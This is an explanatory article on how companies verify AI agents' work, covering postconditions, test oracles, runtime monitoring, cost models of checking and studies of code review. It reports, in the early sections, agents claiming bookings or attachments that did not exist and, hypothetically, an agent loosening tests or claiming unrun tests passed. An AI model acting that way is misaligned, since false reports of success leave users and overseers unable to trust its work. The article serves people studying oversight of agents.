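# Verifying the work of autonomous AI agents in deployment

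## What has to be checked, and what it is checked against

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change other systems, such as a code repository, a customer database, a mailbox or a payments service. Companies now let agents write code, change records, send messages and move money with little human attention. Verifying an agent's work means checking whether it did the task correctly, without relying only on the agent's own report.

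Accountants and software testers have long done similar work, but agents add two complications. The program that does the work also reports on it, usually in fluent and confident prose. An agent can also behave differently each time it gets the same request. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives this variation as one reason to keep measuring AI systems after release.

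### What a run leaves behind

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final message. The model receives the request and a description of its tools, then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result. This loop repeats, with the model reading each result and writing the next call, until it writes a message to the user instead. The trace is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls and tool results.

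A finished run can produce an artefact (a patch, a spreadsheet), changes in other systems (a new database row, a sent email) and a report to the user. Any one of these can be wrong while the others are fine. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

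*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent, built on a large language model (LLM), whose report of a flight booking did not match the outcome. The agent clicked through a booking page without taking the snapshot that would have shown it the result. It announced success anyway, added both flights to the user's calendar and told the user that the booking was complete, without ever verifying it. The real calendar entries made the claim look better supported than it was. Another agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached when it was not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false successes, which are failed tasks that an agent reports as completed.

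### A refund: the attempt and its effect

Take an invented online shop. A customer sends back a pair of boots and asks for her money. The shop's agent has one tool for the payments service and one for the orders database. It looks up the order, asks the payments service to refund $120, sets the order's status to "refunded" and writes to the customer that her refund is complete and should reach her card within five days. That message sounds right, and it is compatible with all of the following:

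- The payments service never made the refund. The request timed out and the agent carried on as if it had worked.
- The service made the refund twice, because the agent sent the request again after a timeout.
- The money went to the wrong customer, or to the right one for the wrong order.
- The payments ledger shows the refund but the orders database still shows a paid order, so somebody may refund it again next week.
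- The agent changed a second order while it was updating the first.
- The customer had no right to a refund, or the agent never checked who she was.
- The refund is fine, and the agent made up the five days.

Several of these come from the gap between the agent's tool call, which only requests an action, and the change that the action makes in the world, in this case money moving. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call as four items (a, r, S, S′): the action, the response the agent gets back, the state of the world before, and the state after. It calls a tool atomic if the response faithfully reflects the step from S to S′. Agent software typically assumes that tools are atomic, but real services often break this assumption. A timeout can arrive after the server has already done the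 work, a compound action can partly complete while the response code indicates success, and a database can return old data for a while after a write. Another process can also change a record after the agent last read it.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) argues that a stronger model cannot make up for this missing evidence. An agent issuing a refund may see the same timeout whether the refund went through and the response was lost, or the refund never happened. Retrying pays the customer twice in the first case, and giving up leaves her unpaid in the second. A stronger model can guess better which case it is in, but no model can be sure of acting correctly in both, because the fact that separates them is missing from its input. Either the agent needs more evidence, or the service has to make a retry harmless.

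A check can pass without showing that the work was done correctly, and this problem is much older than AI agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) notes that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered, but that applications had little use for it. They needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message, which only the receiving application could provide. The paper also describes a network at MIT that checked each packet of data on every hop between gateways, which led programmers to assume that transfers were reliable. One gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data internally, where no check applied. Because nobody compared the files that arrived with the files that were sent, the errors corrupted parts of an operating system's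 source code, and the owners had to check their files by hand against old printouts.

The refund can be checked against the payments ledger, which is the system of record for whether the money moved. A system of record is the database or service whose contents settle a question. Engineers at Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, also advise inspecting the billing system instead of rereading the chat, and looking for changes that should not be there.

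The checker tests the ledger against a postcondition, a fact that must hold in the system of record after an action if the action succeeded. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues treat it as a function C(S′) that returns 1 if all the expected effects are present and correct, and 0 otherwise. For the boots, it could require that the ledger holds exactly one refund for this order, that the amount is $120, that the refund has gone through, and that the order's status is "refunded". It must require exactly one refund because a check that merely looks for a refund would pass a double payment. In their invoice example, a check that a row exists would pass a half-finished write, so the postcondition also compares the invoice number and the amount. Somebody who knows the business has to write the postcondition, because no software can derive it from the tool call alone.

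Even a complete postcondition covers only part of what "correct" means. Wang scores whether a run reached the requested state separately from whether it followed the task's policy. If the return window has closed, the correct run is one in which the agent refuses and no money moves. The ledger can also look correct when the agent skipped a required identity check, which only a rule about the trace would catch. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks the final state for a processed refund, and the trace for an identity check and a refund of no more than $100. The $120 refund would fail this test even if it went through without error.

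### A bug fix: where the right answer comes from

The same shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and a customer complains that it charged her for shipping on an order of exactly $50. A second agent, which works on the shop's code, finds the faulty comparison, corrects it, adds a test and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that somebody reviews before merging it into the product. Its final message is that it has fixed the threshold and all tests pass. Again, much could be wrong:

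- The agent corrected the checkout page but not the invoicing code, so customers see free shipping and then pay for it.
- The new test would have passed on the old code too.
- The agent deleted or loosened a test that stood in its way.
- The tests ran before the last edit, or never ran.
- The change breaks something that no test covers.
- The pull request includes edits that its description leaves out.
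- The agent applied the $50 limit to the price before discounts, and the shop meant the price after.

The repository is a system of record for what the code now contains, and anyone can rerun the tests, but neither settles the discount question. A checker also needs an independent way to know the right answer, and software researchers call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. An oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". That is correct, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the oracle has to get this rule from somewhere. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot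 of effort.

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and asked what a person would cite to defend the verdict in each. They distinguish seven possible sources: a written specification, the current code, a separate implementation, an earlier version, general signs of trouble such as a crash, criteria that a person supplies, and the model's own knowledge. In the case of the shipping bug, a test that treats the current code as correct will catch later changes to the code but accept the bug that is already there. Having another model review the pull request doesn't establish what the verdict is based on, since that model may be relying on the shop's written policy or on a guess about how shops usually work. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal's view that some sources deserve more trust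 than others rests on a conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and they grant that a bad specification can be worse than a well-tested reference program.

A specification is a statement of what counts as correct, precise enough to check against. "Free shipping on orders of $50 or more" is not precise enough, because it doesn't say whether the $50 is counted before or after discounts. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes a property, which is a set of traces, from the text that describes it, and notes that an English description may leave the intended set unclear. Formal languages remove the ambiguity but add a translation step. On one benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning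 language had the right meaning. A written specification can also be a poor guide to what people want. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer.

Ground truth, meaning the facts used to judge a claim about a run, therefore differs in kind between the two examples. For the refund, establishing it mostly means looking in the right database. For the bug fix, part of it is a decision about what the shop intends, and the people involved may disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) acknowledges that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. It therefore uses a partial oracle, which only has to determine whether a given test should pass on a given version of the code.

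Oracles can have bugs too. *TinyMonOS* (2026), about an operating system written entirely by AI, counts 12 defects in the project's oracles. The test runner silently skipped one test because the test had no expected result. Another test kept passing on broken code because it wrote and read its data with the same wrong formula. Some improvised checks printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed. No oracle caught any of these defects. The agent noticed them while reading the output, which was lucky, because a false pass is the error an agent is most likely to build on.

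### Testing, proof, monitoring and observability

People use "verification" and "monitoring" for several activities that need different inputs and support different conclusions. Bartocci and colleagues warn that researchers in their field disagree about the difference between runtime verification and runtime monitoring, and Rao and colleagues count any type of measurement after deployment as monitoring. In the table, monitoring means only that a program, the runtime monitor, reads events during a run and checks whether a stated rule is kept or broken.

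| Activity | Input | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Chosen tasks, a test environment, an oracle for each task | The agent passed or failed on these tasks, in this environment |
| Proof | A formal model of the system (or its code) and a formal specification | Every execution of the model satisfies the specification, or some execution breaks it |
| Runtime monitoring | Events from one run and a stated rule | This run keeps the rule, breaks it, or has not settled the matter yet |
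| Observability | The records that a running system emits | No verdict: people can work out what happened, and perhaps why |

Testing the refund agent on two hundred invented customers gives evidence of how it handles those customers in a test shop, but does not show what happened to the woman with the boots.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes two methods of proof: model checking, which automatically examines all executions of a system, and theorem proving, which works like a proof in mathematics. Both often work on a model of the system rather than the program itself, which may behave slightly differently. A shop could plausibly prove that the code around its payments tool never sends two refund requests with the same order number, but proving that the agent will always refund the right person is much harder. According to Dantas and colleagues,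 no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan at the level of the whole task.

Runtime monitoring checks the current execution rather than all possible executions. In Leucker and Schallhart's definition, a monitor is a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It needs no model of the system's internals, which makes it well suited to agents. A monitor could detect a violation of the rule "no refund before an identity check", but enforcing the rule also requires the surrounding software to block the offending call. A monitor can judge only what it receives. The agent's tool calls and the responses to them show what was attempted, so the monitor also needs a reading from the ledger to judge the effect. For some rules, no finite sequence of events is enough for a verdict.

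Observability is the ability to work out what a system did from the records it emits. These include logs, which are stored records of events, whether the agent, its software or another system wrote them. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies tools for producing such records, uses "trace" for the path of one request through several services, which is similar but not identical to the agent's trace. In the primer's example, a shop's website can be up 100 percent of the time and still not always add the black shoes when a customer clicks on them. Good records alone are not enough to identify this as a failure, because someone has to compare them with what the customer asked for.

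### Cost, logs and the limits of monitoring

Anyone who deploys the refund agent or the coding agent has three practical questions to settle. One is how much time and money checking a piece of work takes, compared with producing it. An agent that writes a patch in minutes saves little if a reviewer needs an afternoon to check it.

Another question is when a log can serve as ground truth. The refund agent's trace may contain a response from the payments service that reads "success". A checker has to decide whether that is enough evidence or whether someone must check the ledger. The answer may depend on who wrote the log entry and who could have changed it.

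The last question is which facts about the refund or the bug fix the shop's monitor still could not verify, even if it read every event it received and applied every rule correctly.

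## Deciding how much checking a task is worth

An agent's work is worth checking when the losses a check prevents outweigh the effort it takes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision for one worker and one task. The worker can do the task herself, hand it to an AI and accept the result unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself from scratch.

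### The cost of one task

In their model, the task has an expected cost of

C_w × (1 − d) + d × [C_a + C_v(s) + C_w × φ(s) × (1 − p_a)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the probability that the worker hands the task to the AI.
- s is the effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1.
- C_w is what it costs her to do the task, and C_a is what it costs to run the AI.
- C_v(s) is the cost of checking with effort s.
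- p_a is the probability that the AI gets the task right.
- φ(s) is the detection rate: the probability that a check with effort s finds an error, if there is one.

The last product in the brackets is the expected cost of redoing the work. The AI makes an error with probability 1 − p_a, the worker notices it with probability φ(s), and she then spends C_w.

This sum leaves out the damage from errors that she misses. Huang and colleagues put that into a separate utility function, with a benefit b_W for success and a loss ℓ_W for failure. For a single task it is simpler to add one figure, L, for the cost of an undetected error (it equals b_W + ℓ_W), and to assume that the worker's own work is always right. Suppose the task takes her 60 minutes, running the agent costs the equivalent of 1 minute, and a 20-minute check finds 90 percent of errors. An error that slips through costs 300 minutes to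 put right. Writing p for p_a and φ for the detection rate of this one check, the options compare as follows, in minutes:

| Option | Expected cost | p = 0.8 | p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it oneself | C_w | 60 | 60 |
| Delegate without checking | C_a + (1 − p)L | 61 | 7 |
| Delegate and check | C_a + C_v + (1 − p)φC_w + (1 − p)(1 − φ)L | 37.8 | 22.7 |

If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, delegating with a check comes to 1 + 20 + 10.8 + 6 = 37.8 minutes and is clearly the best choice. Delegating without the check is slightly worse than not using an agent.

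Subtracting the cost of checked delegation from that of unchecked delegation gives the condition under which checking pays:

C_v < (1 − p) × φ × (L − C_w)

The right-hand side is the probability that there is an error and the check finds it, multiplied by the time saved by finding it. That time is L minus C_w, because the worker avoids the damage but has to redo the task. At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.9 × 240 = 43.2 minutes, well above the 20 minutes that the check takes. At p = 0.98 it is only 4.3 minutes, and the check would be worthwhile only if the damage L exceeded about 1,170 minutes, or nearly twenty hours.

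L is an average, and a few very bad errors can account for most of it. If one undetected error in a hundred caused a loss of 100,000 minutes and the others 300, the average would be about 1,300, and the 20-minute check would be worthwhile even for the agent with the 98 percent success rate. A company that estimates L from the errors it usually sees will therefore do too little checking wherever a rare error could be ruinous. The model also leaves out false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct work and redoes it, checking takes another 4.8 minutes per task at p = 0.8, and more as the agent improves, because there is more correct work to reject.

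The 90 percent detection rate is optimistic. Huang and colleagues derive a much lower one from data on clinicians who made diagnoses with and without an AI's output. One clinician, working alone, matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5 percent. According to the model, checking took up more than nine-tenths of the clinician's time with the AI and caught about 9 percent of its errors. At that rate, the 20-minute check in the example would save less than 5 minutes even at p = 0.8. The estimate is fragile because the AI alone got 14 cases right and the pair got 15, a difference of one case. Huang and colleagues offer it only to show how the model could be fitted to data. Still, it suggests that time spent on review shouldn't be used as a measure of errors found.

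### Why better agents get less checking

As an agent's error rate falls, the value of checking its work falls in proportion, but each check takes just as much effort. A worker who stops checking a reliable agent may therefore have correctly judged that the checks are no longer worth the effort. Laziness or misplaced trust can lead to the same behaviour, but neither is necessary to explain it.

Improving an agent can increase the number of undetected errors. In the example with L = 300, checking is still worthwhile when the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 1 percent of tasks end with an undetected error. If the agent improves to 91 percent, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the share of tasks with an undetected error rises to 9 percent. It returns to 1 percent only when the agent reaches 99 percent. The worker is right to stop checking, because her expected loss falls from 29.4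 minutes to 28, but anyone downstream who bears the consequences of the errors will disagree.

Huang and colleagues model this conflict by giving the worker's employer its own payoffs. With their example figures, the worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. Any effort she spends is subtracted from her payoff, and 30 percent of it is subtracted from her employer's. She gets the task right 75 percent of the time. Suppose the task takes her only 1 unit of effort, but she cannot spot the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 65 percent of the time, she does the task herself, because that is worth 3.5 to her and delegating is worth 3.1. If the AI improves to 70 percent, delegating is worth 3.8, so she switches. The value to her employer then falls from 7.2 to 6.2, because the AI is still right less often than she is.

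Her choice changes abruptly because, for a given amount of checking, her expected payoff is a straight line in d. The line is highest at one end, so she delegates either always or never. A tiny change in her ability or the AI's can switch the slope from negative to positive. Huang and colleagues find a middle region of partial delegation only when they add a penalty that grows faster than d.

If the worker can cut a check short, checking time can fall more gradually as p rises. Suppose that each extra minute catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, and that 20 minutes still catch 90 percent. The best length would then be about 15 minutes at p = 0.8, 9 minutes at p = 0.9, and zero at about p = 0.96. A fixed 20-minute review must be either done in full or skipped, which is why checking stopped between p = 0.90 and p = 0.91.

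An employer can also change the worker's incentives by paying her to check. In the model, this makes checked delegation attractive to more workers, if the employer can observe how much checking they do. The clinician's figures show the weakness of this remedy, since the employer would be paying for effort.

### The economic argument

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) They give every task two costs. The cost of automating it is

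c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

Here H stands for how much measurement the task requires, K_C for computing power, A for public knowledge and K_IP for a firm's private knowledge. Computing power and knowledge keep growing, so c_A keeps falling. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

where w is an expert's wage, t_fb is the delay before anyone can tell whether the result was right, and S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Computing power does not appear in this formula. Experience shortens the job, but experienced people are scarce, and their wages may rise faster than their speed.

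A firm will use an agent when the cost of automating the task (c_A) is lower than the wage of the person the agent replaces. It will verify the agent's work only if the cost of verification (c_H) is no more than it is willing to pay for safety. When tasks are cheap to automate and expensive to verify, Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will rationally deploy agents without verification because they expect their own share of any loss to be smaller than the cost of checking. Other people bear the rest of the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect such tasks to become more common because automation removes the junior work through which people become experts, and experts' corrections become training data for the agents that replace them.

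Verification is scarce partly by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that someone has turned into a measurement, such as a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code), as execution. They count only the remaining checks as verification, and it would be surprising if those took little effort. A company needs to know how much of the checking for its own tasks falls into that remainder. In the refund example, most of the postcondition stops counting as verification once somebody writes the database query.

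The formula for c_H also counts waiting time as work. Catalini and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the verifier is liable for the result until the outcome is known. But if a refund takes five days to settle, nobody has to watch it during that time, and a single query the next week can check a thousand refunds. The delay can still cause harm, because the agent may repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. That harm belongs in L, and limiting how much the agent can do in the meantime is a better response to it than adding hours of expert time.

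The most important assumption is that people remain the verifiers. Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers and grant that their cost falls as computing power grows. But they expect these checkers to accept the agent's mistakes because the two share blind spots. They represent this with a penalty factor, which they assume to be much larger than 1 but do not estimate. In the cost model, shared blind spots appear as a low detection rate. For the agent with p = 0.98 and L = 300, a 20-minute human check was not worthwhile. An AI check that costs the equivalent of 1 minute and finds half of the errors saves 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. If it finds only a tenth of them, it saves about half a minute and is not worthwhile.

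A company can measure this detection rate by having experts recheck a sample of work that the AI checker has passed. It has to use errors the agent really made, since planted errors may be easier to spot. The rate also depends on what the checker has access to. A checker that queries the ledger or runs the code deserves more trust than one that only reviews the agent's transcript, because it has evidence the agent may have lacked.

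Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, is more sceptical about automatic checkers, at least for scientific papers, because in tests they miss too many serious errors to work as a filter. Ma adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but even a better verifier must still go through each one. This supports the prediction that checking will lag behind production in fields whose product is papers or something like them, but it does not establish that the checker has to be human. The argument about incentives is stronger than either prediction, because it requires only that the firm deciding how much to check bears less than the full loss.

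### What a check costs, and how many fit into a day

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, measured both costs for one kind of product: misleading news articles. They had seven language models write the articles, and gave the results to a fact-checking agent with access to web search. The averages per article for four of the models were:

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Fact-checking (US cents) | Ratio |
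|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |

The ratio varies so much mainly because the price of writing varies. Fact-checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents, whichever model wrote it. These costs are estimated from the agent's activity, and about two-thirds of the total is for web searches, at 2.5 cents each. Some of the money was spent on claims the agent could not settle because they required an expert or unpublished data.

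These ratios are weak evidence about code. The articles were meant to mislead, and checking them meant searching for outside evidence, whereas a checker can run a program and see what it does. But someone checking code may also have to find out what a shop meant by "orders of $50 or more", a kind of problem the fact-checkers didn't have. The absolute costs are also small. Someone paid $60 an hour earns 18 cents in about 11 seconds, so even a check that costs 169 times as much as the writing can be a bargain.

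In fact the ratio has no place in the decision about a single task: C_a is missing from the condition for checking, because the company pays it either way. Cheap production matters because it increases the number of things to check. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that generate possible discoveries, verify them and learn from the ones they accept. If generating a candidate costs c_gen and verifying it costs τ on average, a fixed budget covers

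budget / (c_gen + τ)

candidates. The number of new discoveries is roughly this figure multiplied by the probability that a candidate is both new and valid, and by the probability that the verifier accepts it if so. When τ is much larger than c_gen, the budget for verification sets the pace, and a cheaper generator hardly helps.

In the worked example, a budget of 480 minutes covers 22 tasks, not counting time spent redoing tasks. If the agent took no time, it would cover 24. If each check took 10 minutes instead of 20, it would cover 43. A company whose agents already work quickly therefore gains more from faster checks than from faster agents, as long as the faster checks find as many errors.

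Avestimehr and colleagues also show why a slightly careless check can become a serious problem. An agent might look for security flaws in the shop's code, with a reviewer who accepts every real flaw along with 2 percent of the mistaken reports. At first, 30 percent of the reports describe new, real flaws, and fewer than 5 percent of the accepted reports are wrong. Once the easy flaws are gone, perhaps only 1 percent of the reports are real. If the reviewer is just as careful as before, two-thirds of the accepted reports are now wrong. To get back to 5 percent, the reviewer could accept only about one in 1,900 mistaken reports. The checking therefore has to become more precise as real flaws become rarer, even though it seems to be yielding less.

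The throughput formula assumes that every candidate gets a check. If the budget covers only some of them, the best way to divide it depends on how well the company can guess which ones are wrong.

### What makes a check cheap or expensive

In the worked example, with p = 0.8, using the agent is pointless if a check takes more than about 42 minutes, because the worker could do the task herself for less. How close a real check comes to that limit depends mostly on the task.

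Mathematical proofs in a formal language are among the easiest work to check. Avestimehr and colleagues use them as their example of nearly perfect verification, because a program checks every step and does not accept an invalid proof of the stated theorem. Finding the proof may have taken an enormous amount of work, but the checker does not have to repeat any of it. Their other examples are progressively harder to verify. Laboratory tests of a proposed molecule can err in both directions, and testing a new scientific hypothesis may take years or require instruments that do not yet exist.

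A precise specification helps most when the result comes with a certificate, meaning extra information that makes the result easy to confirm. For example, the factors 89 and 97 take some searching to find, but one multiplication then confirms that 8,633 is not prime. A refund number can also serve as a certificate if the checker looks it up in the payments ledger. Many claims can be either proved or disproved with a short certificate, but not both. One order with the wrong shipping charge proves that the shop's code has a bug, but no single order proves that the bug is gone. Similarly, an agent that finds a penalty clause in one of forty contracts can point to the page, but if it reports that none of them has one, the checker has to read all forty to confirm it.

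Quick feedback also reduces the effort of checking, because the checker can try the result and see whether it works. A programmer learns within seconds whether a change compiles. A shop that lets an agent write its discount offers may not know for months whether they brought customers back, however carefully it reviews them on the first day, and by then the season and the competition will have changed too.

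Checking also takes a lot of work when somebody knows the requirements but hasn't written them down. Ma describes this problem in scientific papers. The author knows which evidence supports which claim and what the argument assumes, but the paper includes only part of this, so each new reader has to reconstruct what the author could have written down once. Ma proposes that researchers publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph that links each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions, so that a reviewer can check one link at a time.

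The same approach would suit the shipping fix. The coding agent could state which rule it applied, which files calculate shipping, and which test covers an order of exactly $50. That would save three reviewers from each having to work this out, although they would have to confirm that the list of files is complete. Rerunning the tests would take almost no effort. Someone who knows what the shop intends would still have to decide whether the $50 counts before or after discounts. If nobody has written that down, finding the right person may take longer than the agent needed to write the patch.

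## Human review of code written by agents

The reviewer of the shipping fix has four jobs. She works out what the change is for, including whether the $50 threshold applies before or after discounts. She reads the changed lines and the code around them. She runs the program with an order of exactly $50, or at least checks the automatic test results. Finally, she judges whether the change fits the rest of the codebase, since the shop may already have a function for comparing order totals, and the invoicing code may need the same correction.

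A reviewer can ask a colleague why he wrote a patch a certain way. An agent will also answer that question, but it may never have had the background the reviewer is asking about. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of the 195 who gave a usable account of how their communication changes with such code, 60 percent described asking for concrete evidence that it works, 38 percent said they have to reconstruct missing intent or project context, and 29 percent look for a person who will take responsibility for the change. Tests reassure them less than before. One respondent had stopped skimming new tests because an agent can write many that make coverage look perfect but still miss the important cases.

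Survey respondents also rated how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed all automatic tests. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour) | 52.3 | 19.7 |
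| Performance improvement | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| Login or security code | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The gaps are probably overstated, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. The big drop for refactoring still makes sense, because the claim that the code's behavior hasn't changed is hard to test, and a reviewer who accepts it is mostly relying on the author's understanding.

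Reviewers also comment differently when an agent wrote the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classified the opening comments of review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31 percent of people's comments on human-written code, but only 17 percent on agent-written code. Reviewers of agents' code more often just told the author what to change. Perhaps they don't expect a useful answer from an agent. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, then said it couldn't, and the reviewer asked it to mention such limits before offering.

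### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By the end of the study period, about 90 percent of its pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

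Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would be misleading, because the early adopters had already been far more productive. He and colleagues therefore compare each developer's output after starting to use AI with the same developer's output before. From this they subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and "staggered" because people started in different months. The preferred model is

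log(y_it) = α_i + γ_t + β × Adopted_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i wrote in month t. The term α_i absorbs everything stable about the developer, and γ_t everything that affected the whole company in that month. Adopted_it is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and ε_it is unexplained variation. The estimate of β is 0.201, which means about 22 percent more pull requests.

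That average does not show how the gain grew over time. In a version of the analysis that separates the initial gain from later ones, output rises by about 12 percent when a developer starts using AI and reaches roughly 1.5 times the original level at the amount of use seen in April 2026. Output per active developer across the company rose by a factor of 2.09, and He and colleagues cannot tell how much of the gap between 1.5 and 2.09 is also due to AI.

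β measures a causal effect only if the adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption, but developers chose when to start and may have changed their habits in the same month. Two estimators that use only people who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison put the average gain at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the amount.

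Earlier productivity trials are now mostly of historical interest. In one from early 2025, cited by He et al., AI made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. He et al. also cite a 2026 study by Heilman et al. of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which found about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most.

The company's reviewers had to deal with the extra output:

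| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person. In a silent approval, the reviewer clicks "approve" and writes nothing, so the record doesn't show whether she read the code. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests, so their number grew with the total. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled.

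If these percentages share a baseline with the volume figures, people wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labelled pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge and received about 9 percent more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret the delay as a bottleneck, in which code was written faster but the capacity to review it stayed fixed. The company decided which pull requests got the label, and the labelled ones may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

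Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request, which is what someone paid $60 an hour earns in about 19 minutes. A short review may therefore cost no more than generating the code.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-labelled change than to open a new feature. He et al. take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and the AI label may favour safer changes. A growing volume of new code also dilutes the share of reverts. Somebody has to notice a problem before reverting the change that caused it, which may take longer if nobody has read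 the code.

The comparison between adopters and their colleagues does not establish what caused the changes in review. Automated review reached everybody at about the same time, which left no comparison group, so He et al. only describe the trend. The study also covers only one company, with generous budgets and many new repositories. The gain in output was small and not statistically significant in repositories from before 2022.

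### What reviewers catch in production code

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses better data on where code came from. The researchers, who work at Google, studied a large technology company that they don't name. The company's software recorded whether AI or a person produced each piece of text as developers worked, so the researchers could follow the code through review and into production without guessing its origin later.

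The study covers 3.52 million code changes in all languages from April 2025 to April 2026. Its detailed analysis covers 10.46 million lines of C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. "AI-generated" includes everything from automatically completed lines to code written by agents, so the results are not about agents alone.

Compared with human-written changes, the AI-generated C++ changes had:

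- 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are comments that the author must resolve before submitting the change
- 1.39 times as many comments overall
- 1.19 times the time to merge
- about 1.3 times the rate of build failures, where the software fails to compile or pass its automatic checks
- about 0.9 times the rate of reverts.

Tran and colleagues don't adjust the review figures for the size of the change, although the median AI-generated change had 89 lines and the median human one had 33. Reviewers may well have written fewer comments per line on the AI's code. The unadjusted ratio is therefore weak evidence that AI writes worse code line for line, but it is still useful to a team planning its reviewers' time, because they have to review the changes at their actual size.

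Tran and colleagues take the low revert rate as a sign that tests and reviewers stop most serious errors. Open-source data are compatible with this. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from popular Python projects with as many human ones. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. Both results concern code that had already passed the project's checks, so they don't show how good the agents' code was before review, or that the checks are unnecessary.

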